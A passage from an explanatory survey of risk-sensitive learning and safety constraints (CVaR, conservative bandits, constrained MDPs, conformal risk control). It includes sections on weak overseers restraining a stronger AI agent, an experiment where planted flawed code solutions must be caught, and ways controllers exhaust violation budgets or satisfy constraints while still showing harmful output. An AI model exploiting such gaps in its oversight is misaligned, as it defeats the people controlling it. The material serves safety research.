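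The drawback is extreme caution over long runs. With two steps at q = 10%, an accident that happens on one day in a hundred already receives full weight. Over 10,000 independent decisions at q = 1%, each step adds its own CVaR, which is 1 for both policies, so A and B tie again at 10,000 units each. That is the score of a policy that does harm at every decision, and it is about 50 times the harm A actually does. An overseer with a long deployment would have to raise q at each step to get a usable figure, and the figure would then no longer describe any particular share of runs.

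The static criterion also has a practical method if the overseer can commit to a plan. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, build on a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott. Once the threshold c is fixed, the remaining problem is to minimise the expected excess over c. The best policy then depends only on the present state and how much of c the run has not yet used up. Wang, Kallus and Sun work with rewards, so their equivalent is the part of a reward target that the system has yet to earn.

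Under static CVaR, a system's behaviour depends on whether the run's total harm has passed a threshold. Harm that keeps the total below the threshold is not penalised, so the system has no reason to avoid it. Once the total has passed the threshold, every further unit of harm counts equally, and the system minimises expected harm for the rest of the run. After a bad start, it would therefore accept a small chance of an enormous loss if that slightly lowered the expected loss. Most people would want a system in trouble to become more careful, but static CVaR gives it no incentive to do so.

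### Learning which option has the best tail

A bandit learner can look for the arm with the lowest CVaR of loss instead of the lowest mean. Its CVaR regret over T rounds is

Σ [CVaR(arm played in round t) − CVaR(best arm)],

where the best arm is the one with the lowest CVaR. Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, prove that the limit of Lai and Robbins has a close counterpart for this regret. A consistent learner's minimum number of plays of an inferior arm is again about ln T / d, but d is now the least information per reward that separates the arm from some distribution whose CVaR would match the best arm's.

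Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, were the first to prove that Thompson sampling can reach the limit for CVaR with bounded rewards, and they tested their method on a simulated farming problem. When there is a finite list of possible rewards, the learner counts how often each arm has produced each one. In every round, for each arm, it draws a random reward distribution that is plausible given the counts and calculates its CVaR. It then plays the arm with the best CVaR. The draws vary widely for an arm with few plays, so the learner returns to it from time to time.

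Chang and Tan extend the proof to a class of risk measures that change only slightly when the underlying probabilities change slightly. VaR is not in this class. If the chance of a disaster in a run of Policy B rose from 0.995% to 1.005%, the VaR at q = 1% would jump from zero to 10,000, and a learner could not realistically collect enough data to determine whether the chance was above or below 1%.

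In these logarithmic bounds, the effect of a small q is inside d and hard to see. A lemma in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) makes it clearer. If losses lie between 0 and U, the error in an estimated CVaR is at most U/q times the largest error in the estimated distribution function. After n observations, the latter is of order 1/√n, so the error in CVaR is of order U/(q√n). To detect a gap of Δ between two arms, a learner that relies on this estimate needs about U²/(q²Δ²) plays. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) compares four earlier algorithms whose bounds all have this factor of 1/q², which grows by a factor of 400 between the mean (q = 1) and the worst 5% (q = 0.05).

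Wang, Kallus and Sun show that the number of plays needed in the worst case grows by a factor closer to 1/q. They consider two arms that each do either no harm or one unit of harm, the first with probability q and the second with probability q − ε. The worst fraction q of the first arm's outcomes is all harm, so its CVaR is 1. The second arm's CVaR is 1 − ε/q, so a difference of ε in probability becomes a difference of ε/q in CVaR. The learner still has to detect the difference in probability, and each play provides only about ε²/q of information, so it needs on the order of q/ε² plays. In terms of the CVaR difference Δ = ε/q, that is 1/(qΔ²).

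With q = 1% and ε = 0.1%, for instance, one arm does harm 1% of the time and the other 0.9% of the time. Their CVaRs are 1 and 0.9, and telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 plays. An ordinary bandit learner could detect the same gap of 0.1 between two means in about 100 plays. Comparing CVaRs takes longer because only harmful outcomes give information about the tail, and they occur in about one play in a hundred.

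With N arms and T rounds, an adversary can set ε near √(qN/T), which is just too small for the learner to detect in time. Each round spent on the wrong arm then costs ε/q, and the total is of order

√(NT/q).

Wang, Kallus and Sun prove that no learner can beat this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They give an upper-confidence rule that achieves the rate up to logarithmic factors. Its bonus is smaller than usual because the excess beyond the tail threshold is zero in most rounds and therefore has a variance of at most q. A learner needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same average CVaR regret at q = 0.1% as at q = 10%.

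### Problems with states

Wang, Kallus and Sun also study Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Their processes are small enough to represent in a table, with S states and N actions. The learner plays K episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. The regret in an episode is the CVaR of the best policy's total reward minus the CVaR of the total reward under the learner's policy. Because this is the static criterion, the state must include how much of its reward target the learner has yet to earn.

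In the worst case, regret is at least of order √(SNK/q). The hardest problems are trees that give rewards only at the last step, so each path behaves like one arm of a very large bandit. Wang, Kallus and Sun's algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, guarantees regret of order √(SNK)/q in general, which is ten times the lower limit when q = 1%. They match the lower limit only by assuming that every policy's total reward has a continuous distribution whose density stays above some positive minimum. This excludes policies with a few discrete outcomes, such as success and disaster.

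Yuanlong Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the continuity assumption without changing the algorithm. The earlier proof needed continuity to show that the variance of the shortfall below the learner's reward target was small. Chen instead notes that a target of zero always scores zero, so any target the learner chooses must have an estimated score of at least zero, which means its estimated average shortfall is at most q. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean. The variance is therefore also at most q, plus an estimation error that shrinks with experience.

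The leading term of the regret is now √(SNK/q) for every distribution of total reward, up to logarithms, but other terms still grow as 1/q. With 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps and q = 1%, the leading term is guaranteed to dominate them only after about 40 billion episodes, even ignoring logarithms. The result also assumes that the learner knows the reward distributions in advance and has to learn only how actions change the state.

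### The average inside CVaR regret

CVaR regret sums one number per round or episode, which depends on the option the learner chose rather than on the outcome that followed. Dividing the sum by T gives another average, and a low value, like low ordinary regret, does not rule out a few ruined runs.

Per-decision CVaR also does not limit the harm over a whole run. If Policies A and B are the two arms and q is 1%, both have a CVaR of 1 per decision. A learner that plays B in all 10,000 rounds therefore has zero CVaR regret but about a 1% chance of causing a disaster. To prefer A, the learner would have to treat the whole run as one episode, and would then need many runs to learn from.

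Some researchers apply CVaR to the learner's total regret instead. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, point out that papers on risk often apply CVaR to different random quantities. They study the average regret over the worst fraction q of runs, where each run includes the random draw of an environment from the least favourable distribution. With H steps per episode, their upper bound has a leading term of order H√(SNK) · log(1/q), ignoring other logarithmic factors. For problems with three states, they prove a lower bound of order H√(NK log(1/q)).

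A small q is much cheaper here than in CVaR regret, where it multiplies the bound by √(1/q). The reason is that the algorithm already comes with a bound that holds with high probability. If regret can never exceed M, and exceeds some level b with probability at most δ, then

CVaR(regret) ≤ b + Mδ/q.

Setting δ to q/M makes the last term equal to 1, and b grows only with a power of log(1/δ). This works for any algorithm whose regret bound grows this slowly as δ, the allowed probability of exceeding the bound, shrinks.

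It doesn't work for the optimised bandit learners that Fan and Glynn studied, whose chance of a regret above x falls only as 1/x. If that law held exactly up to a maximum regret of 5,000, the mean regret would be about 10, but the CVaR would be about 490 at q = 1% and 2,600 at q = 0.1%. An overseer who judges learners by their worst runs can therefore use the CVaR of total regret as a single figure to justify extra exploration. But the regret in Bongole and colleagues' bounds leaves out luck, as in the last row of the table above, so it includes the harm from settling on the wrong policy but not from a chance disaster while following a policy.

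### Holding one run to a target

All the learners so far assume that an option's loss distribution stays the same. But a deployed language model faces users who change their behaviour, sometimes on purpose to get harmful answers. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that drops this assumption and controls the CVaR of the losses that actually occur in one run. It uses conformal inference, which adjusts a cautiousness setting so that a system meets an error target, without a model of how the data arise.

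In each round t, the controller chooses a setting λₜ, such as how strictly to filter a model's answers. An adversary who knows λₜ then chooses the loss function, which determines the loss Rₜ. The goal is to bring the CVaR, the average of the worst fraction q of the losses R₁, …, R_T, down to a target r. If the goal were to limit an ordinary average, such as a violation rate, the controller could tighten the setting after a loss above the target and relax it otherwise. This fails for CVaR because whether a loss belongs to the tail depends on the other losses, including future ones.

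The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula removes the difficulty. For a fixed threshold c, the quantity inside the minimum is an average over rounds. Nobody knows the best c before the run ends, so the controller also chooses a threshold cₜ in each round and charges itself an artificial loss

ℓₜ = cₜ + (1/q)(Rₜ − cₜ)₊.

If Reg is the regret of these thresholds against the best fixed threshold in hindsight, then

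CVaR of the run = average of ℓₜ − Reg/T.

The controller has two tasks. The first is to hold the average of the artificial loss ℓₜ at the target r. It does this by changing λₜ in proportion to ℓₜ − r, so the filter becomes stricter when ℓₜ is above r. The second is to choose thresholds cₜ with low regret. A standard online learning method is enough for this because ℓₜ is convex in the threshold. The method raises cₜ when a loss exceeds it and lowers cₜ otherwise. The upward step is (1 − q)/q times as large as the downward step, or 5.7 times for q = 15%, so the steps balance when 15% of losses exceed the threshold.

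For this purpose, regret must not be very negative either. Thresholds that follow a changing sequence can do better than any fixed one, and the artificial losses would then look fine while the true CVaR was above the target. Chen and colleagues prove that the regret of their thresholds stays within a constant times √T of zero in both directions. It follows that

CVaR of the run ≤ r + C/√T

for every sequence of bounded losses, including one that an adversary designs. Comparable methods for average loss approach their target at a rate of 1/T. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of learning about rare events, and they prove that no method can choose thresholds with regret of a lower order than √T.

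The constant C makes the guarantee weak when q is small. For losses between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof add up to a C of about 18 when q is 15%, so after 10,000 rounds the run's CVaR is at most about 0.2 above the target. When q is 1%, C is about 2,600, so with a target of 0.1 the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for roughly the first eight million rounds. C also grows in proportion to the range of losses, so a system that can do 10,000 units of harm in one round has a constant 10,000 times as large. If harm has no upper limit, the theorem doesn't apply, and if its mean is infinite, CVaR is infinite for every q.

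Chen and colleagues tested the method on toxic language. Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, produced several answers to each of a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. A filter blocked every answer that scored above λₜ for toxicity. The loss was the highest true toxicity, from 0 to 1, among the answers that got through, or 0 if the filter blocked them all. The researchers set q to 15% and the target to 0.1, and discarded the first 100 rounds. They selected answers in three ways: evenly across the range of toxicity, with a steady drift towards more toxic answers, and with a drift interrupted by sudden jumps.

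The CVaR of the run settled close to 0.1 in all three conditions, but fluctuated more under the two kinds of drift. The controller made the filter much stricter as the answers became more toxic. A fixed setting, which the researchers chose from the first 1,000 samples for comparison, held CVaR well below the target but blocked far more than necessary. The controller therefore improved usefulness over the fixed setting, but not safety. It also ended near the target with tails between 10% and 25%, though smaller tails started from higher values.

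The test is less demanding than the theorem in some respects. An existing scoring model stood in for a human judge and supplied the "true" toxicity scores, while the filter's scores came from a version of that model retrained on biased data. The controller saw the true score after every round, whereas a real overseer would have only a fallible judge. Developers who fine-tune a language model with CVaR as the objective face the same problem. The test also used no tail smaller than 10%, but the bound is weakest for tails of 1% or less.

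Serious individual failures can occur even when CVaR is perfectly controlled. A CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 15% of answers allows 1.5% of all answers to have maximum toxicity, if the others are harmless. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the tail contains 1,500 answers, so one answer with the maximum loss adds less than 0.001 to the CVaR. This may be acceptable for offensive language, but a catastrophe would also count as only a small deviation, and the controller would tighten the filter only afterwards.

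A second experiment divided money between American shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The controller cut the share of risky assets most during crises such as that of 2008, and the CVaR of daily losses stayed close to the 1% target over the whole period. CVaR over the most recent 180 days still rose modestly in each crisis, because the controller responds to losses after they occur.

The theorem also assumes that the strictest setting reduces the loss to its minimum. A language model can satisfy this assumption by not answering. An investor who holds only bonds can still lose money, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the second experiment. It also doesn't cover a system with no harmless way to stop, such as one flying an aircraft.

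## Safety constraints and harm budgets

A safety constraint limits the harm a system may cause while it pursues its objective, such as revenue or the number of tasks solved. It leaves that objective unchanged, whereas CVaR changes the quantity the system minimises. A safety budget is a constraint that sets a fixed allowance of harm, violations or risk for a whole run. A system gains nothing by staying further inside the limit than it has to, so the protection depends on which quantity is limited.

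### Four quantities to limit

Researchers mostly constrain one of four quantities: the expected harm of a run, the average share of decisions that break a rule, the chance that a run contains any violation, or the system's cumulative performance relative to a trusted default at every moment. The table applies one constraint of each kind to Policies A and B over 10,000 decisions. The last row assumes that every decision earns 1 unit before harm is subtracted, and that the default also earns 1 unit per decision and does no harm.

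| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per run of at most 150 units | Fails (200) | Passes (100) |
| Harm in at most 1% of decisions on average | Fails (2%) | Passes (0.0001%) |
| Chance of a disaster in a run of at most 0.1% | Passes (none) | Fails (about 1%) |
| Expected earnings of at least 90% of the default's at every moment | Passes (98%) | Passes (99%) |

Only the third limit excludes B. Any cap on expected harm low enough to exclude B would also exclude A. The third limit works because it caps the chance of the disaster specifically. A cap on the chance of any harm would exclude A as well, since nearly every run of A includes some harm.

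The strictest version allows no violations. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines a hard constraint as one that keeps the system inside a set of safe states at every time step. In its model, the current state and the action determine the next state exactly, so a good enough controller can comply with certainty. When chance events can cause the harm, as with A and B, an overseer who wants the system to act at all has to accept a nonzero probability of harm.

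### Banking reward before exploring

A limit on cumulative performance suits an organisation that already has something that works. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind the revenue of the present one. They model this as a bandit with a default arm, whose mean reward μ₀ is known, and N alternatives. If m₁, m₂, … are the mean rewards of the arms that the learner plays in each round, the constraint is

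m₁ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every round t,

where α is the tolerated shortfall, 10% in this case. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each round on the default adds αμ₀ to it, and each round on an arm with a mean below (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

The learner doesn't know the true budget because it doesn't know the means of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, therefore works with a lower bound. In each round it does the following:

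1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence limit for the mean of every alternative. The lower limit is never below zero, the smallest mean the model allows.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper limit as its candidate, as an ordinary upper-confidence rule would.
3. It works out what the budget would be after playing the candidate if every alternative were only as good as its lower limit.
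4. It plays the candidate if this figure is zero or more, and the default otherwise.

Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 10%. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget, and testing an untried arm with a lower limit of zero could use up 0.45, so the learner plays the default nine times before its first test. With four alternatives, an allowed error probability of 1 in 10,000 and the simplest confidence limits in the paper, an arm with a true mean of 0.6 needs about 140 tests before its lower limit rises above zero. Until then, each test requires nine default rounds.

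The slow start costs less over a long run than it might seem. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed error probability, Conservative UCB respects the constraint in every round and has a regret of order

√(NTL) + NL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what an unconstrained upper-confidence rule would incur, and the second is the price of the constraint. Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler plan, in which the learner plays only the default until it has banked enough to cover the worst regret of the whole run, and then explores freely. That plan multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding to it. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the unconstrained regret is 200. The constraint adds 80 under Conservative UCB, while the simpler plan raises the total to 4,000.

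Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added regret of order N/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run. This added regret grows as the tolerance α shrinks. If α is proportional to 1/T, the learner can do only a fixed amount of exploration however long the run is, and they call the problem "trivially hard".

Their constraint is on mean rewards, so it doesn't protect against an option like Policy B, whose mean is excellent. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives and guarantee it with certainty instead of high probability. Their learner explores only when the reward it has already collected would satisfy the limit even if the next reward were zero, the lowest possible. The added regret doesn't grow with T.

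This rule works because the learner can lose so little in a single round. Suppose the default earns 1 unit per round, α is 10%, and a new option might cause a loss of 10,000 units. The learner would then have to play the default for more than 100,000 rounds before trying the option once, which is ten times the length of the run. A guarantee about realised rewards therefore rules out risking a disaster early, but it would eventually permit the risk because it lets accumulated rewards offset the loss. That is reasonable for a company's cash flow but not for a catastrophe, which neither earlier nor later good decisions can make up for.

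### A trusted default when people only compare

Many AI systems learn from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. The learner then finds out how far apart two options are but never how good either is in absolute terms, so it can't add up rewards as Conservative UCB does. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) proves that the safety test of an earlier conservative algorithm can fail badly in this setting. On one problem in the paper, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T, even if the learner knows exactly how good the default is.

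Their solution is to score an item by its probability of beating the best item available, which depends only on differences and is at most one half. At every round, the total score of the better item in each displayed pair must be at least 1 − α times the default's total. The learner starts with a safety budget of zero and proposes the pair of promising items that would teach it most. If c is an upper bound on the pair's regret, showing the pair changes the budget by at least

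1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s,

where s is the default's score. The learner shows the pair if the budget would stay at zero or above. Otherwise it falls back on the default, which adds αs.

Comparing the default with itself would give a random result and teach the learner nothing. The learner therefore pairs the default with an informative item, which is always allowed because only the better item in the pair counts. As a result, the learner falls back on the default only a limited number of times, and the added regret doesn't grow with the length of the run.

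Deb and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with 50 items per round, a tolerance of 5% and 10,000 rounds. Without the constraint, the learner's total score fell to 83.9% of the default's on average and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner's average never fell below 99.1%. Its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained learner. Always showing the default gave 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. With a more general class of preferences and a tolerance of 2%, the conservative learner again stayed above the required minimum, but its regret was 2.69 times that of the unconstrained learner. The researchers tuned both learners outside the range that the theorems cover, so these results are experimental evidence of safety but do not illustrate the theorems' guarantee.

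The constraint only protects users from seeing two poor answers together. A system could satisfy it while showing a good answer beside a dangerous one in every round. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version in which every displayed pair must meet the standard, but that version would limit harm only if the standard applied to the worse answer in each pair.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

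A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety limit to an ordinary one. Each of the H steps in an episode gives a cost, such as an amount of harm, as well as a reward. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in one episode, V_d(π) its expected total cost and b the limit, the problem is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_d(π) ≤ b.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose a whole run is one episode and expected harm is limited to 150 units. Policy A earns more than Policy B but exceeds the limit, and their expected harms average 150. If these were the only two policies, the best plan would be to choose between them by a fair coin toss before each run, for an expected harm of exactly 150. The optimum uses the whole allowance whenever more harm brings more reward.

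A learner that starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions will break the limit at times. Efroni and colleagues therefore measure two regrets over K episodes. With πₖ as the policy in episode k and π* as the best policy within the limit, they are

Reward regret = Σ [V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ)]

Violation regret = Σ [V_d(πₖ) − b].

If there are several limits, the violation regret is the largest of the sums.

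Total reward regret and total constraint violation can both be zero even if the learner is unsafe half the time. Suppose the limit is 10 units of harm per episode and the best permitted policy earns a reward of 100. In odd episodes the learner uses a policy that does 20 units of harm and earns 120, and in even episodes it uses one that does no harm and earns 80. The excesses and shortfalls cancel, which Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. They also define strong versions of both regrets that count only the positive terms. Over 1,000 episodes in this example, the strong violation regret is 5,000 and the strong reward regret is 10,000. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a car in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, noting that driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't undo a crash in this one.

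Cancellation is a practical problem because the most widely used methods cause it. In these methods, the learner maximises reward minus harm multiplied by a penalty weight. The weight rises after an episode above the harm limit and falls after one below it. These adjustments overshoot, so the policy swings between too much caution and too little. The average over all episodes approaches the optimum, even though the policy in use at any moment may not.

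Efroni and colleagues obtained strong regrets of order √K with a slower method that solves a large linear programme in every episode, and left open whether Lagrangian methods could avoid cancellation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) reached √K with a Lagrangian method, but the method required heavy computation and had to be given a policy strictly within the limit at the start. The 2024 paper removed both requirements by adding two damping terms, one that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly and one that keeps the penalty weight from swinging. Its strong regrets grow as K^0.93, which is about 5,200 for 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 for √K.

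In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) present an algorithm that aims for a stricter limit than the real one. This safety margin shrinks roughly as k^(−1/6) in episode k. The learner's errors shrink at least as fast, so the margin eventually covers them completely and violations stop. The total violation then stays nearly constant however long the learner continues. The algorithm loses some reward as a result, because the margins add up to order K^(5/6) over K episodes, or about 2,200 for 10,000 episodes.

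A nearly constant bound on violations can still be very large. The proof allows for an initial phase in which every episode breaks the limit by the maximum amount, and the bound on the length of that phase grows at least as the ninth power of H, the number of steps per episode. For five-step episodes, 5⁹ is about two million. In experiments on random problems with 20 states and five-step episodes, Zuo and colleagues scaled the safety margin down by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical one was too cautious. Violations stayed near zero, which is encouraging for the method but doesn't test the theorem's settings.

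All these results assume that the learner observes the harm its actions cause and that each episode starts afresh, with no harm carried over. They also assume that some policy stays within the limits, and the pricing methods need one that does so by a margin. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to be given such a policy, but it takes the size of the margin as an input. The first two assumptions suit a simulator or a laboratory robot, but they fail for a catastrophe, after which there may be no next episode.

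Strong violation regret counts only positive terms, but each term is still an average because V_d is an expected cost. If a whole run is one episode and the limit is 150 units, Policy B has zero strong violation regret even in a run that ends in disaster. An overseer can deal with this by setting the cost to 1 for an episode that contains a disaster and 0 for any other. The expected cost is then the chance of a disaster, and the limit b can be 0.1%.

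Learning under such a limit takes an enormous amount of data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, an algorithm needs SNH³/ε² episodes if the policy it returns may violate the limit slightly, and SNH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if that policy may not violate it at all. The permitted error is ε, and ζ is how far below the limit the safest policies stay, with S states and N actions as before. The second figure is H²/ζ² times the first. With ten steps (H = 10) and ζ = 1, that is a factor of 100, but if the limit is a 0.1% chance of disaster, ζ can't exceed 0.001 and the factor is at least 100 million. The guarantee of no violation covers only the returned policy, so the algorithm may violate the limit while learning.

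### Calibrated Collective Oversight

The controller that held the CVaR of toxic answers to a target has an older, simpler counterpart for the ordinary average, which comes from conformal decision theory (Lekeufack et al., 2024). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the theory to weak overseers who have to restrain a more capable agent, in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight.

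In each state s, the agent proposes several actions and gives each action a a utility U(s, a). One option is always a safe baseline a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score every option. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from the baseline's:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

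where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The idea comes from attainable utility preservation, a method for avoiding side effects that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies to an action that the overseers rate more highly than the baseline. They don't have to agree on what is good, but they do have to notice that a harmful action differs from a harmless one.

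The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where λ sets the level of caution. It then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − r),

where r is the target for the average loss and η is a step size. With a target of 10%, a full violation raises λ by 0.9η and a harmless action lowers it by 0.1η, so λ stays level when one action in ten is a violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T decisions, the average loss equals r plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. Above some level λ̄ the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, and the system always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ falls again and can never exceed λ̄ + η. It follows that

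average loss ≤ r + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T,

where λ₀ is the starting value. No assumption about probabilities is necessary, and the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require a baseline that is always available and never harmful, overseers whose scores always separate other actions from the baseline to some degree, and a loss that the controller sees correctly after each decision. If the loss arrives up to D decisions late, the bound on the average rises by D/T. Random errors that average out to zero also do limited damage, whereas a judge that makes the same mistake every time would steer λ to the wrong level.

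Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real programming issues. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each task, and in about half the tasks the most thorough solution contained a deliberate flaw. Ten overseers based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the solutions. With a target of 10%, the system accepted a flawed solution in 9.7% of tasks. In a text-based adventure game with labels for unethical actions, the violation rate at the same target was 10.9%, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

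The update rule pushes the average towards the target whether the overseers are good or bad, so the close match to the target is weak evidence of their quality. Their quality affects how much useful work remains. At the 10% target, the software system solved 15.3% of tasks, compared with 12.0% when it always chose the baseline. When it ignored the overseers, it solved 29.0%, with 55.0% flawed solutions. In the game, the system kept more of the benefit at the same target, with a reward of 49.0, compared with 35.0 for the baseline and 54.0 without oversight.

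An average rate is a poor limit for catastrophes. A target of 0.1% still permits ten violations in 10,000 decisions, and if each causes 10,000 units of harm, the total is 100,000 units. The controller also tends to use up its permitted violations, because after a long safe period it lowers λ until a violation occurs or there are no more harmful actions the agent would prefer. The bound permits further violations at the start of a run. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, it permits 11 in addition to the ten.

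Lowering the target doesn't solve this. To keep the chance of a disaster below 0.1% over 10,000 decisions, the target rate would have to be about one in ten million. With that target, the bound rules out even a single violation only if λ starts at its maximum, λ̄ + η. From there, λ falls so slowly that the system would choose the baseline for its first ten million decisions, and so for the whole run. Overman and Bayati describe the method as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

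### High probability at each round

A low average also allows a learner to deploy a very risky policy now and then. Suppose that it picks a policy with a 1% expected loss in 95 rounds out of 100 and one with a 50% expected loss in the other five. The mean is about 3.5%, which satisfies a target of 5%. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, published in November, limit how often this can happen. If ℓ is the expected loss of the policy that the learner deploys in a given round, their goal is

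P(ℓ > r) ≤ δ

in every round. With δ = 1%, the learner in the example would fail.

The learner has a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the risk of each from past data. Those data depend on which policies it used before, so it weights each past observation according to how likely the candidate would have been to produce it. It also adds a margin to every estimate. The margin has to cover the largest underestimate among the candidates, because searching for a policy with low estimated risk tends to turn up one whose risk was underestimated. The learner deploys a candidate only if the estimate plus the margin is at most r, and otherwise uses a fallback policy that it already knows to be safe.

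Guo and colleagues tested this on diagnosing breast cancer, choosing investments and answering questions about safety. In all three, their method had a lower risk than methods that control risk only in expectation, and it met the target as often as required. However, their proof that the probability of exceeding the target is at most δ is asymptotic, so the bound may not hold after any particular number of rounds.

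Even an exact guarantee of this kind would give only modest protection over a long run. With δ = 10%, the value in two of the three tests, 1,000 rounds in 10,000 could have a risk above the target. In the other 9,000, the target limits only the expected loss, so the actual loss in a round could still be higher. Setting r to one in ten million would give the right kind of limit, but the learner would need data to support it. If a policy has made n independent decisions without a disaster, its chance of disaster per decision is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that this chance is at most one in ten million would therefore take 30 million decisions without a disaster, or 3,000 runs of 10,000 rounds.

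### A ledger of expected harm

An overseer who can't wait for that much evidence can estimate the harm from each action before it happens. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) does this for AI agents that use software tools. Its system sits between the agent and the tools. For every proposed action, it estimates the probability that the action is wrong and the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes whether people could reverse the action. It then runs the action directly, checks it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person for approval, whichever minimises the remaining expected harm plus the cost of the check.

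The system can also keep a running total of the estimated harm, p × c, of each action it runs directly. If the next action would take the total over a budget, the system sends that action for a check instead. The expected total harm of the directly run actions stays within the budget as long as no action's true expected harm exceeds its estimate. This holds even when the failures are related, because expected values always add up.

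The theorem requires every harm estimate to be an upper bound. In a simulation with 6,000 test sequences of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds, that premise failed on 54% of the directly executed steps, because a well-calibrated estimate is right on average and therefore too low in many individual cases. The errors largely offset one another when summed, so the harm from directly executed actions exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10% and the larger by 2%. But the ledger does not count the harm that remains after checks, which made up about half of all harm.

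The budget also increased harm. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the system that used the same amount of computing. Seriously harmful errors occurred in 7.02% of sequences without the ledger and 11.82% with it. Early actions used up the allowance, and the system then used its checks on low-risk actions because they came late. The version with the ledger asked people for approval half as often, for 4.3% of actions instead of 8.7%, so part of the difference reflects less human work. The simulation relies on assumptions about how effective each kind of check is, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

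Better estimates would fix the failed premise but not the choice of what to limit. With perfect estimates, the ledger would record 0.01 units per decision for Policy B and 100 units for the run, so a budget of 150 would never stop it. A separate budget for disasters would restrain B if the overseer could estimate probabilities as small as one in a million. Either kind of budget would still undercount the harm from actions that are harmful only in combination, because the ledger assesses each action separately.

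## Ranking catastrophe above every other loss

A safety budget lets a system use up whatever harm or risk the budget allows, but a lexicographic order has no such allowance. It compares options on one criterion first and uses a second only to break an exact tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. If the first criterion is the chance of a catastrophe, an overseer will choose Policy A over Policy B because only B can cause one. The overseer would make the same choice even if B's chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, however much small, repairable harm A did.

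### Expected utility without continuity

The usual case for maximising expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, every outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher average. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the axioms in this form:

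1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if p is as good as q and q is as good as r, then p is as good as r.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking.
4. Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

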